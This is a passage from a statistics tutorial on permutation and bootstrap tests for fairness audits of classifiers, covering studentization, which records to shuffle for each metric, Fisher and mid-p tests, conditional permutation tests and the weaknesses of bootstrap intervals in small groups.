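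Step 6 replaces the faulty last line of the published algorithm. Dividing that line's count by the number of shuffles would not fix it. If 990 of 999 shuffled values fall below the real one, the division gives 0.99, which is close to one minus the p-value. For a test that rejects large values, the correct p-value is (1 + 9)/1,000 = 0.01.

Chung and Romano stress that the randomness of the bootstrap does not threaten the exact guarantee. The real arrangement of labels and every shuffled one go through the same noisy calculation, so under the sharp null the real t is still equally likely to take any rank among the t values.

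Bootstrapping the standard error for every shuffle adds computing time. With 999 shuffles and 200 bootstrap samples per group, the auditor computes the metric about 400,000 times. A formula such as DeLong's avoids the bootstrap and is preferable where one exists.

### The faster version and its cost

DiCiccio and colleagues also describe a faster implementation, which divides all the shuffled gaps by one common standard deviation and so avoids a separate bootstrap for each shuffle. It still divides the real gap by its own standard error.

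In large samples, a single standard error can be used for all the shuffled data sets, because nearly all of them have about the same mix of records and so nearly the same standard error. The shuffled gaps divided by their common standard deviation approach the standard normal distribution, and so does the real gap divided by its own standard error if the metrics are equal. The common number has to describe the shuffled gaps, because dividing both the real and shuffled gaps by the real gap's standard error would give the same result as the plain test.

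With the shortcut, the test is no longer exact under the sharp null. Hoeffding's argument requires the same rule for computing the statistic under every arrangement of the labels, but the shortcut uses one rule for the real arrangement and another for the rest. If the real standard error happens to be small, the statistic for the real gap is inflated in a way that the statistics for the shuffled gaps cannot be.

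The first example, with ten sick people, shows how much this mistake can change the p-value. Suppose the classifier misses three of the five people in group B and one of the five in group A. The exact one-sided p-value is 0.26. The real gap is 0.4, and dividing it by its own standard error, √(0.24/5 + 0.16/5) = 0.28, gives 1.41. The 210 shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of 0.33, and dividing a shuffled gap of 0.4 by that gives 1.22. Only the five placements with a gap of 0.8 exceed 1.41, so the p-value falls to 5/210 = 0.024.

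An auditor using the shortcut this way would call the gap significant whenever at least three of the four misses fell in group B. Given four misses, that happens 26% of the time when the classifier treats the groups identically. Studentizing each arrangement separately gives the correct p-value, 0.26. The shortcut is reasonable for audits with hundreds of errors in each group, but it should not be used for small groups, where an exact test is most attractive.

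### How quickly the repair takes hold

We can't tell from a limit theorem how large the groups have to be, so the evidence comes from simulations. Ritzwoller and colleagues also ran the studentized test in their earnings experiment, with 10,000 shuffles per sample. Its statistic is the difference in averages divided by √(s²_men/m + s²_women/n), where m and n are the numbers of men and women in the sample.

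For a sample with 20 men and 80 women, the variance formulas predict that the plain test rejects about 7% of the time with the original earnings and about 18% when the women's variance is a third as large. The studentized test rejected about the correct 5% of the time in both settings. Real earnings are a harder case than simulated normal data because they have long tails.

Nowak and colleagues tested much smaller samples, though for a single AUC rather than a gap between two. They tested whether the AUC between two samples is 0.5, drawing the samples from normal distributions with the same center and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The classical Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test uses a variance that assumes identical distributions, so in effect it has the same flaw as the plain shuffle test. The table shows how often each test rejected the true hypothesis at the 5% level. The studentized version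 uses DeLong's variance and 10,000 shuffles.

| Sample sizes (standard deviation 1 / 3) | Classical test | Studentized shuffle test |
|---|---|---|
| 45 / 15 | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| 15 / 45 | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| 10 / 7 | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| 7 / 10 | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The studentized test's rejection rate is within about 1.5 percentage points of the target even with 17 observations in all. Overall, though, Nowak and colleagues preferred a t-distribution approximation with a slightly modified variance, which stayed closer to 5% in their scenarios. With identical distributions on a five-point scale and seven observations per sample, the studentized shuffle test rejected only about 2.4% of the time because so many shuffles tied.

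An auditor might compare the median size of a prediction error between groups. Dividing by the standard error takes much more data to repair the test for medians, because the standard error of a median depends on how densely the data lie around it, which is hard to estimate from a few points. Chung and Romano drew samples from two normal distributions with the same median and very different spreads, and ran one-sided tests at the 5% level with 999 shuffles, 10,000 times per setting. With 13 and 21 observations, the plain test rejected 15.2% of the time and the studentized test 14.6%. The plain test's rate was 23.1% with 101 observations in each group and 22.5% with 401, while the studentized test's rate fell to 6.2% and then 5.3%. The studentized test needed a few hundred records before its result was trustworthy.

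### Prepivoting

*Prepivoted Permutation Tests* (Fogarty, 2021) gives a more general method. The auditor takes any p-value that is valid in large samples for the equal-metric null and uses one minus that p-value as the test statistic. The auditor recomputes this statistic in every shuffle and ranks the real value among the shuffled ones as usual. This is called prepivoting because it makes the statistic pivotal before the shuffling starts.

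Using one minus a large-sample p-value as the test statistic works because, under the null hypothesis, the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every population, and so is one minus it. The real and shuffled statistics therefore have the same limiting distribution, as the studentized gaps do. Shuffling also makes the test exact under the sharp null, a guarantee the ordinary p-value lacks.

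Fogarty describes two versions of prepivoting. Gaussian prepivoting computes the p-value from the normal limit. For a single gap, it gives the same test as studentizing, since a larger |t| always means a smaller p-value. Bootstrap prepivoting computes the p-value from bootstrap samples of each shuffled data set. When it is applied to the raw gap, the error in the type I error rate shrinks like 1/√n, no faster than with the Gaussian version. When it is applied to a studentized gap, the error can shrink at least as fast as 1/n, provided the metric is smooth enough. This requires bootstrapping every shuffled data set and, if the standard error also comes from the bootstrap, bootstrapping each of those bootstrap samples too.

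The extra machinery is rarely worth using for a single gap in false negative rate or AUC. It is mainly useful for statistics that studentizing cannot fix.

### Where the division fails

The clearest case where dividing by the standard error is not enough is a test based on the largest of several gaps. Bertanha and Chung (2022), in *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates*, give the example of a maximum absolute difference across several averages. Suppose an auditor studentizes the accuracy gap and the false negative rate gap and reports whichever is larger in absolute value. Each studentized gap is standard normal in large samples, but the distribution of the larger one depends on how strongly the two are correlated. The 5% cutoff would be 2.24 if they were independent and 1.96 if they were perfectly correlated. In the shuffled data, the gaps have the correlation implied by the mixture of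 the two groups. This can differ from the real correlation, so the shuffled distribution can again fail to match the true one, though less severely. Bootstrap prepivoting solves this by estimating the distribution of the maximum, including the effect of the correlation.

An auditor might compare the average prediction error for 40-year-olds in each group, estimating each average partly from people of nearby ages. Such estimates improve more slowly than ordinary averages as the data grow, and Chung and Romano's theorem doesn't cover them. Bertanha and Chung extend the theorem to this case, where the studentized test is again exact under the sharp null and valid in large samples under the weaker one. Their result depends on the estimate having a normal limiting distribution and a variance that the auditor can estimate.

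In practice, small cells cause more trouble than exotic metrics. If the classifier misses nobody in a group, the formula gives that group's miss rate a variance of zero, as if the rate were known exactly. AUC has the same problem when every positive record in a group outranks every negative one, because all the V and W values are then 1. If the classifier misses all five sick people in group B and none in group A, both variances are zero and computing t means dividing by zero, even though the evidence of a gap is as strong as a data set of that size can give.

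The auditor should choose a rule for zero standard errors in advance and apply it to the real data and every shuffle, which keeps the test exact. One option is to treat the ratio as infinite when the gap is nonzero and as zero when the gap is zero. For a single AUC, Nowak and colleagues set a minimum variance of 1/(n₁²n₂²), where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes.

Shuffling often protects the auditor from being misled when a small group has no errors. Suppose the data contain only sick people, 12 in group A and 200 in group B, and the classifier misses none in group A and 30 in group B. Then t is 5.9, and the normal approximation gives a p-value of a few in a billion. But about 15% of shuffles also leave group A without a miss, and each of these produces the same t, so the studentized shuffle test gives a p-value of about 0.15.

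This protection depends on the shuffled groups having cells as small as the real ones. In the audit with 2,700 records in group A and 300 in group B, group B has about 60 positive records but about 222 after a typical shuffle. If the classifier misses 3% of positive records in both groups, group B will have no misses in about 16% of audits, and the gap will then look about eight standard errors wide. Only about one in a thousand shuffles leaves group B without a miss. The studentized test therefore rejects a true hypothesis at least 16% of the time, and in each of those rejections group A appears to be the worse-served group. The theorem still holds, but it protects the test only when the group with the fewest positive records has enough misses to estimate a variance. An auditor can avoid the mismatch by keeping each group's number of positive records fixed at its real value in every shuffle.

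## Which records should be shuffled for which metric?

To test the false negative rate, an auditor can shuffle group labels only among people who have the disease, which keeps each group's number of positive records fixed. In the audit with 2,700 records in group A and 300 in group B, group B then has no false negatives in about 16% of shuffles. This happens equally often in real audits, so the outcome no longer looks unusual.

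For any metric that is a single proportion, there is a subset of records in which the equal-metric null and the sharp null are the same hypothesis. Shuffling only within that subset gives an exact test of the equal-metric null, which is the hypothesis the auditor cares about.

### Why the right subset makes the test exact

Suppose the test data contain n people with the disease, and their records are independent. If the miss rate is q in both groups, then, as with the ten sick people in the first example, any particular pattern with m misses has probability

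qᵐ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The number of positive records in each group does not depend on which people the classifier missed, so the outcomes are exchangeable and Hoeffding's proof applies. These numbers are partly due to chance, but the type I error rate is at most α for every possible pair of them, so it is also at most α overall.

The shuffle requires only that records be independent. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) also assumes independence in its test of equal true positive rates, but that test, unlike the shuffle, relies on a large sample.

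DiCiccio and colleagues describe a shuffle within each true label but justify it differently, by assuming that the features of positive records have the same distribution in both groups, and likewise for negative records. This assumption is sufficient, but testing a single rate requires a much weaker one. Even if group B's patients are ten years older on average and have quite different scans, the misses are exchangeable and the test is exact as long as the classifier misses 10% of the sick people in each group.

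The same reasoning applies to any metric that is the share of records in some subset that have a given property. The auditor shuffles only the records in that subset, which are the ones counted in the metric's denominator. For precision, these are the people with a positive prediction. Their true labels are independent yes/no draws, and if the groups have equal precision, every draw has the same probability of being a yes.

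The F1 score does not look like a proportion, but it can be turned into one. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Let J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is the share of true positives among all records that are not true negatives. Then

F1 = 2J / (1 + J),

which always rises when J rises. Two groups therefore have the same F1 score if and only if they have the same J, and J is a plain proportion.

| Metric | Shuffle group labels among | Reason |
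|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all records | each prediction is right or wrong |
| Selection rate | all records | each prediction is positive or negative |
| True positive rate, false negative rate | records with a positive true label | the classifier detects or misses each one |
| False positive rate | records with a negative true label | the classifier clears or wrongly flags each one |
| Precision | records with a positive prediction | each true label is positive or negative |
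| F1 score | records with a positive true label or a positive prediction | each one is a true positive or an error |
| AUC | records with the same true label, and studentize | equal AUC does not imply equal score distributions |
| Calibration error | all records, and studentize | equal error does not imply equal scores and labels |

The choice of which records to shuffle can change the test's result. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 70% of sick people and 90% of healthy people in both groups, and that 80% of group A and 20% of group B are sick. Its accuracy is 74% in group A and 86% in group B. Shuffling within each true label keeps the number of sick people in each group fixed, so the shuffled accuracy gaps also center on 12 points and the real gap does not stand out. Shuffling all records together centers the gaps on zero, so the test can detect the difference in accuracy.

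### AUC and calibration error

AUC depends on the whole distribution of scores, and two groups can have the same AUC with very different distributions. For AUC, shuffling within each true label is exact only if positive records have the same score distribution in both groups and negative records do too. DiCiccio and colleagues state a condition close to this.

Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the AUC is 0.80 in both groups, but all of group B's scores are far below group A's. Lowering all of a group's scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking within the group, so the two AUCs are still equal. But every shuffled group mixes high-scoring people from group A with low-scoring people from group B. If each group has equal numbers of positive and negative records, the AUC gaps between shuffled groups have a standard deviation about 1.25 times that of the real gap, and a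 test at the 5% level rejects only about 1.4% of the time. With other score distributions and group sizes, the shuffled gaps can vary too little, and the test then rejects too often.

Studentizing corrects this in large samples, and the auditor can combine it with shuffling within each true label. The combined test is exact whenever the groups have the same score distribution within each label, even if the disease is more common in one group.

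Calibration error measures how closely scores match outcomes, for example whether 30% of people with scores near 0.3 have the disease. The usual estimate sorts records into bins of similar scores and averages the absolute difference between each bin's mean score and its share of positive records. Two groups can have the same calibration error even if scores are 0.05 too high in one and 0.05 too low in the other.

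Studentizing works less well for this metric than for AUC. Noise inflates an average of absolute differences, more so in the smaller group. Studentizing also relies on a theorem that requires a normal limit, and the estimate is far from normally distributed when a group's scores are almost perfectly calibrated. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether scores run too high for one group can avoid both problems by comparing the groups on a signed average, the mean score minus the share of positive records.

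Another option is to test the sharp null itself. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) compares groups by summing the squared differences between their entire prediction-error curves. It shuffles all group labels and states exchangeability as its null hypothesis, so the shuffle matches the hypothesis. A rejection shows only that the groups' error distributions differ somewhere.

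### Fisher's exact test and the mid-p adjustment

Within the right subset, the data for a single rate form a table with two rows for the groups and two columns, such as missed and detected. Shuffling keeps the group sizes and the total number of misses fixed, so the number of misses in group B, k, describes each shuffle completely. If the groups have n_A and n_B positive records and m misses in total, the share of shuffles with k misses in group B is

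C(n_B, k) · C(n_A, m − k) / C(n_A + n_B, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is Fisher's exact test, and Brainder's *The lady tasting tea experiment* explains why it is a permutation test. The auditor does not need random shuffles, because software can add up the formula directly.

In the earlier audit, the classifier missed 16 of 160 positive records in group A and 8 of 40 in group B. If the miss rates are equal, group B should get 4.8 of the 24 misses on average. Group B gets 8 or more misses in 7.6% of shuffles of the positive records, and 0 or 1, a gap at least as large in the other direction, in 2.6%. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.10, compared with about 0.03 from shuffling all records.

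When there are few errors, ties make Fisher's test conservative, which means it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the chosen level allows. With five sick people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects a true null at most 1.1% of the time, whatever the shared miss rate.

The mid-p adjustment reduces this caution. It counts only half the probability of outcomes exactly as extreme as the observed one:

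mid-p = P(more extreme) + ½ · P(equally extreme).

In the audit with 24 misses, the observed count of 8 has probability 0.049, so using the mid-p value lowers the result from 0.10 to 0.077. With five sick people in each group, the one-sided mid-p test rejects at most 3.1% of the time, which is closer to 5% but still below it.

However, the mid-p test does not guarantee a type I error rate of at most 5%. If the ten people include exactly three misses, all three fall in group B in 8.3% of shuffles. When they do, the mid-p value is 4.2% and the test rejects. The type I error rate among audits with three misses in total is therefore 8.3%, although the average over all possible totals stays below 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe the Fisher mid-p test's violations of the nominal level as rare and minor.

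The gain in power can be worth the risk. In *Bedre hypotesetester i 2x2 tabeller* ("Better hypothesis tests in 2x2 tables"), Lydersen, Laake and Fagerland (2007) consider two groups with true rates of 3% and 20%. Fisher's test needs 60 people per group to detect the difference 80% of the time, and mid-p needs 52. They also reanalyze a trial of epinephrine for children with cardiac arrest, in which 1 of 34 children given a high dose and 7 of 34 given a standard dose survived for 24 hours. The p-value is 0.054 with Fisher's test and 0.030 with mid-p.

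Statisticians have argued over Fisher's test for more than 70 years, partly because it treats the total number of misses as fixed, although no audit fixes that number in advance. Critics say this discards information, while defenders reply that the total reveals almost nothing about the difference between the groups. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015) reviews this debate and finds that the loss is often negligible and that the real problem is the small number of possible outcomes.

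Unconditional tests avoid the dispute and keep the guarantee. They consider every table with the given group sizes, whatever the total number of misses. For each possible value of the shared miss rate, they compute the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The largest of these probabilities is the p-value. In the epinephrine trial, this means 1,225 possible tables instead of 9, and the p-value is 0.028. SciPy, a Python library, includes two such tests, Barnard's and Boschloo's, and its documentation describes both as more powerful than Fisher's test. An auditor with few errors should prefer one of them if a strict guarantee matters.

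### Testing equalized odds with one statistic

Equalized odds involves both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and DiCiccio and colleagues test each with its own permutation test. If the groups are equal on both rates, two separate tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm up to 9.75% of the time.

In a joint test, the auditor shuffles group labels among the positive records and, separately, among the negative records, then computes one statistic from both. If the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, the predictions are exchangeable between groups within each true label, so the test is exact for any statistic the auditor chooses.

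The auditor can divide each gap by its standard deviation over the shuffles before combining the two gaps, because a sum of the raw gaps would mostly reflect the rate with fewer records, whose gap is noisier. The standard deviation depends only on the group sizes and the total number of errors, which no shuffle changes, so the auditor can compute it once and the test remains exact. The statistic can be the sum of the squared scaled gaps or the larger of their absolute values.

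Suppose the audit with 24 misses also covers 40 healthy people in group A and 160 in group B, and the classifier wrongly flags 8 in group A and 16 in group B. It then misses 10% of sick people in group A and 20% in group B, and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people in group A and 10% in group B. Accuracy is 88% in both groups, so a test of accuracy detects no difference. Fisher's test gives p = 0.10 for each error rate separately. A joint test using the sum of squares gives p = 0.046, because two moderate gaps are less likely to occur together than one alone. A joint test using only the larger gap gives p = 0.19, because it ignores the smaller one. The p-value depends on the statistic, so the auditor must choose the statistic before seeing the data.

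For classifiers that output scores, equalized odds at every threshold means that the score distributions are the same in both groups within each true label. Shuffling within true labels also gives an exact test of this hypothesis, using a statistic that compares whole distributions.

### Holding a legitimate factor fixed

Sometimes an auditor accepts that part of a gap has a legitimate explanation and wants to test what remains. Suppose a classifier reads scans from two hospitals and, regardless of group, misses 5% of sick people at the one with newer scanners and 25% at the other. Of the 200 sick people in group A, 160 go to the hospital with newer scanners, compared with 40 of the 200 in group B. The classifier therefore misses 18 people in group A (9%) and 42 in group B (21%).

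Shuffling among all 400 sick people gives a p-value of about 0.001. If the auditor instead shuffles separately within each hospital, group B receives 42 misses on average, which is its actual number, and the p-value is close to 1. Both results are correct because the miss rates differ between the groups overall but not among people at the same hospital.

Shuffling group labels within strata, such as hospitals, gives an exact test if the outcome is independent of group within every stratum. The test needs no model of how people end up in each stratum, because everyone in a stratum has the same probability of belonging to group B and that probability cancels out. The auditor should measure how far group B's count of misses is from its average over the shuffles, since the shuffled gaps no longer center on zero. Strata that contain only one group contribute nothing to the test, so dividing the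 records very finely wastes data.

The score can also define the strata. *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes* (Sohn, Song and Lin, 2024) defines "sufficiency" as independence between group and true label among people with the same score. If a classifier outputs only a few distinct scores, shuffling among records with the same score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

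With a continuous factor such as exact age, almost nobody shares a value, so there is almost nothing to shuffle. Auditors often sort such a factor into bins, but binning removes the test's guarantee, because independence at each exact age does not imply independence within an age range (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018, *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*).

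Suppose that in both groups a classifier misses 10% of sick people in their forties and 20% of those in their fifties, and the auditor puts ages 40 to 59 in one bin. If 80% of group A's sick people in the bin are in their forties and 80% of group B's are in their fifties, the miss rates in the bin are 12% and 18%. With 1,000 sick people per group, a test that shuffles within the bin would wrongly detect an age-adjusted gap about 96% of the time, and more data would raise that error rate.

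Berrett and colleagues cite Shah and Peters's theorem that, when the variables are continuous, a conditional independence test that keeps its type I error rate under every possible null distribution has no useful power against any alternative. An auditor who wants to adjust for a continuous factor therefore has to make some assumption about the data.

### Drawing group labels from a model

The conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues proposed in 2018, assumes that the auditor knows e(z), the probability that a person with other factors z belongs to group B. The auditor gives each record a new group label, B with probability e(z) and A otherwise, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffling, including the ones added to the numerator and denominator. If the outcome is independent of group given z, the real labels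 are one more draw from the same model, so the test is exact.

The conditional permutation test of Berrett and colleagues rearranges the real labels, favoring arrangements that are more likely under the model. Each round pairs up the records at random and decides whether to swap the labels in each pair. Suppose that, judging by age, a person now labeled A has odds of 3 to 1 of belonging to group B, and a person now labeled B has odds of 3 to 1 of belonging to group A. The swapped labels are nine times as likely as the current ones, so the test swaps them with probability 0.9. In their experiments, Berrett and colleagues ran 50 rounds from the real labels to an intermediate arrangement, then another 50 rounds from there for each shuffled copy. Starting every copy from this intermediate arrangement makes the real data and the copies exchangeable.

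Both tests are exact only if the model is right. Suppose the real probability of belonging to group B rises with age more steeply than the model assumes. The redrawn group B then contains too few old people. If the classifier misses old people more often, the real group B will have more misses than the redrawn ones, and an effect of age will look like an effect of group membership.

Berrett and colleagues prove that the type I error rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of all the labels. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. Small errors in the assumed probabilities add up across people. If the true probabilities are all near one half and the model is off by one percentage point for each of 400 people, the distance is about 0.16, so a 5% test could have a type I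 error rate of up to 21%. This is a worst case, and simple statistics such as a metric gap are usually much less sensitive to these errors.

The conditional permutation test is unaffected if the model misstates everyone's odds of belonging to group B by the same factor, because that factor cancels out of every swap. This happens when an auditor oversamples group B but takes the model from the general population. In simulations with 50 records and 20 other variables, using a model with the wrong functional form raised the permutation test's type I error rate much less than the conditional randomization test's, and the permutation test lost only a little power.

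Fitting the model requires only group labels and the other factors, so the auditor can use a large set of records without true labels. Berrett and colleagues took a similar approach with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They used 149,912 rides to model how long a ride takes on a given route at a given time of day, then tested 7,346 other rides. Ride time depended on whether the rider was a member or a casual user (p = 0.001 with both methods), but they found no clear dependence on the date or the day of the week.

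Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, apply the same idea to equalized odds when the true label is a number, such as a person's medical spending, so that few people share a value. Their test redraws each person's group from an estimate of the distribution of group given the true value. For the test statistic, they train a neural network on half of the test data to estimate the classifier's prediction from the group and the true value, then check whether it is more accurate on the other half with the real groups than with the redrawn ones. In a simulation where 90% of people belonged to one group, the test gave p = 0.001 for an ordinary linear model and p = 0.452 for a model they trained to satisfy equalized odds.

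The validity proof by Romano and colleagues assumes the correct distribution of group given the true value, but in practice they estimate it. Sohn and colleagues object that this distribution may be very hard to estimate well when the protected attributes mix categories and numbers, such as race, sex and age. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, avoid this problem by modeling the true value given the attributes and using that model to weight the permutations. The true value is a single quantity however many attributes there are, but their test still depends on the accuracy of the model. If the true label is simply yes or no, the auditor should shuffle within each label, which requires no model.

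## How does it compare with the bootstrap?

A shuffle test produces a p-value but no estimate of how large the gap might be. Partly for that reason, many auditors use the bootstrap, which resamples records with replacement within each group.

The bootstrap estimates how much the gap would vary between audits of the two populations as they are, while shuffling shows how it would vary if there were no group differences. The bootstrap resamples each group's records separately, so each group keeps roughly its own number of positive records. The resampled gaps center on the observed gap, and they have about the right standard deviation in the simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues, which used 200 records per group. The shuffled gaps center on zero, and in that simulation they vary too little unless the auditor shuffles within true labels.

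Hemerik (2026) makes the same distinction in the lecture notes *Multiple Testing*. Permutation tests suit a hypothesis of exchangeability, and bootstrap tests suit a hypothesis about a parameter, such as equal averages. Bootstrap tests are also exact only in the limit of large samples.

### Three bootstrap intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range meant to contain the true value in 95% of repeated audits. A method's coverage is the percentage of audits in which its interval actually does. The three common bootstrap intervals start with the same steps.

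1. Compute the observed gap, T.
2. Draw a sample with replacement from group A's records, as large as group A, and do the same for group B. Compute the gap T* in the resampled data.
3. Repeat step 2 several thousand times.

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the T* values.

The basic interval uses the same two percentiles, L and U, but runs from 2T − U to 2T − L. It assumes that T* varies around T as T varies around the true gap. If resampled gaps are often 14 points above T, then T may be 14 points above the true gap, so the interval has to reach 14 points below T.

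The studentized interval also requires a standard error, se*, from each resample, which gives t* = (T* − T)/se*. If a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*, and se is the standard error in the real data, the interval runs from T − b·se to T − a·se.

The table shows the results of all three for the audit with 16 misses among 160 positive records in group A and 8 among 40 in group B. Each resamples only the positive records.

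| Interval | 95% limits for the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Basic | −3.8 to 22.5 |
| Percentile | −2.5 to 23.8 |
| Studentized | −2.1 to 26.6 |

The resampled gaps have a longer upper tail because group B's miss rate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. The percentile interval therefore extends farther above the estimate than below it, while the basic interval reverses this and extends farther below. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew.

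An auditor can use an interval as a test by rejecting the hypothesis of equal metrics if the interval excludes zero. All three intervals here contain zero, so none of these tests rejects. Some audits compute a p-value directly. *One Size Fits None* (2025), an audit of medical models, resamples each subgroup 1,000 times and uses the share of resampled differences at or below zero as a one-sided p-value, which amounts to a test based on the percentile interval. This p-value can be exactly zero, so the auditor should add one to the numerator and denominator, as with shuffles.

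### Why the basic bootstrap rejected too often

In a simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues where the true gap is zero, the basic bootstrap rejected 10.78% of the time at the 5% level, so a 95% interval built this way would contain the true gap only about 89% of the time. The plain shuffle test was slightly worse, rejecting 12.16% of the time. With 2,000 records per group instead of 200, the bootstrap's rate would be close to 5%, but more data would not fix the plain shuffle test.

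The bootstrap has trouble here because group B has only about 40 positive records, of which the classifier is expected to miss about four. In about 8% of such audits, the classifier misses at most one by chance. The bootstrap resamples only the observed records, so it then underestimates both group B's miss rate and the uncertainty in that rate. With one miss, it estimates the rate's standard deviation as 2.5 percentage points, when the true value is 4.7.

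Suppose group B has one miss among 40 and group A has 16 among 160, so the observed gap is −7.5 points. If the auditor resamples the positive records, the basic interval runs from −15 to about −1.3 points. It excludes zero, so the auditor concludes that the classifier serves group A worse. The studentized interval just includes zero, with an upper end of about 0.4 points. Dividing by each resample's own standard error helps because resamples in which group B has no misses have small standard errors, which make their t* values large in magnitude.

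Based on the simulation, DiCiccio and colleagues recommend a permutation test over a bootstrap. However, they compared a studentized permutation test with an unstudentized bootstrap, so studentizing may explain part of the difference. In large samples, the studentized versions of both methods use nearly the same cutoff, about 1.96 standard errors.

Bertanha and Chung did include a studentized bootstrap, in simulations of gaps estimated near a single point, such as the average error for 40-year-olds. In one of their two main designs, the studentized permutation test had more power than the studentized bootstrap in every case, though the difference shrank toward zero as the samples grew. This is only weak support for the recommendation, because such local averages behave differently from a false negative rate. Ritzwoller and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer the permutation test.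 Its studentized version works under very weak technical conditions, and the bootstrap may fail under those same conditions even in large samples.

### Resamples without errors

If a group has n positive records and m misses, the chance that a resample of those records contains no miss at all is

(1 − m/n)ⁿ.

If a group has one miss in 10 records, the chance that a bootstrap resample of it contains no misses is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With four misses in 40 records, it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The miss rate is 10% in both cases, but the chance depends on the number of misses, m, and is roughly e⁻ᵐ whatever the size of the group.

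With one miss, more than a third of the resampled miss rates are exactly zero, and the rest take only a few values. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which proposes different tests for small and large groups, describes two problems that result. Resamples with an empty cell can leave the metric undefined, as when a group has no positive predictions and therefore no precision. The resampled values are also lumpy and skewed, so the intervals are off-center and too narrow. In moderate and large groups, the bootstrap gives the same limits as the normal approximation, so it adds computing time without adding accuracy.

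*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of fairness fixes for early warning systems, contains an example of an empty cell. It reports percentile intervals from 5,000 resamples for a group of 42 people whose gender was unknown. Before any fix, the system's true positive rate for them was 66.7%, and its false positive rate was 12.5%, with an interval from 0% to 27%. These two rates imply 3 false positives among 24 negative records. About 4% of resamples of those 24 records contain none of the three. The interval cuts off only the lowest 2.5%, so its lower end is exactly zero, although a system that made three false positives cannot have a false positive rate of zero.

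Resampling positive and negative records separately solves part of the problem, because every resample then has the records needed to compute metrics that require both kinds, such as AUC. *meval*, a toolbox for comparing model performance across patient groups (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), does this for such metrics when samples are small. But if the classifier missed no positives in a group, no resample will contain a miss either, and the bootstrap interval for that group's miss rate will contain only zero.

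The number of records needed for a reliable interval depends heavily on the metric. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, measured the coverage of several kinds of interval on 24 medical imaging tasks with 19 trained models for each, and found that the sample needed ranged from a few dozen cases to several thousand. Those intervals were for a single model's performance, whereas a gap between two groups depends on two such estimates, one of which often comes from a small group. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that the percentile interval, probably the best known of the bootstrap intervals, badly under-covers in small samples. *One Size Fits None* presents its bootstrap test as a safeguard against chance variation in small subgroups with few positive cases, which is where the bootstrap is least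 reliable.

### Statistics that cannot fall below zero

Some auditors report the absolute size of a gap, ignoring its direction. A bootstrap interval for the absolute gap is misleading when the real gap is small.

Suppose two groups have exactly the same AUC in the test data and the standard error of the gap is 5 points. The resampled gaps scatter around zero, but their absolute values average about 4 points and have a 2.5th percentile of about 0.16 points. The percentile interval for the absolute gap therefore excludes zero even when the data show no gap, and an auditor who rejects equal performance on that basis will do so almost every time.

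If Δ is the true gap and σ is the standard error, noise in the observed gap biases its square upward, to an average of Δ² + σ². The bootstrap resamples from the observed data and adds noise again, so the square of a resampled gap averages about Δ² + 2σ². With no true gap and σ = 5 points, a typical observed gap is 5 points and a typical resampled gap is about 7.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study the variance of a metric across groups, which for two groups is half the squared gap. Sampling noise inflates this variance, and bootstrap resampling adds a second layer of noise. They show that if an auditor subtracts only the first layer and then bootstraps the corrected estimate, the resulting intervals have very poor coverage. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both layers. On a real income data set, the uncorrected measures indicated statistically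 significant disparities, but the corrected measures did not.

The same problem affects ABROCA, a common measure in education research. ABROCA is the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Chance alone makes any two estimated curves differ somewhere, so the area is always positive. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that its distribution is skewed toward larger values when the groups' AUCs are similar and the samples are small.

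*Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that one model's ABROCA for students from more deprived areas was 0.004, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.005 to 0.016, which excludes both zero and the estimate itself. A permutation test of the same value gave p = 0.87. The audit therefore uses the permutation test to decide whether an ABROCA value is significant, not whether the bootstrap interval excludes zero.

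Shuffling works better because chance inflates the shuffled areas too. When the audit compared richer and poorer students on single mathematics topics, the median area was 0.029 with the real labels and 0.018 with shuffled labels, so only the excess over 0.018 is evidence of a difference. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) also proposes a randomization test for ABROCA, after finding that no standard distribution fits the statistic.

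However, the two inflations match only if the shuffled groups resemble the real ones. If one group has few positive records, its real ROC curve is noisier than the curves of the shuffled groups, and the shuffle test can reject too often. Studentizing does not easily fix this, because the area is not normally distributed when the curves are equal. Shuffling within each true label reduces the mismatch.

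The bootstrap does not have this problem with a signed difference. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* uses it to compare two models on the same students and finds that the more accurate model's ABROCA is higher by 0.005, with an interval from 0.0025 to 0.0068. For a single pair of groups, an auditor can avoid the bias by bootstrapping the signed gap.

### What the bootstrap does better

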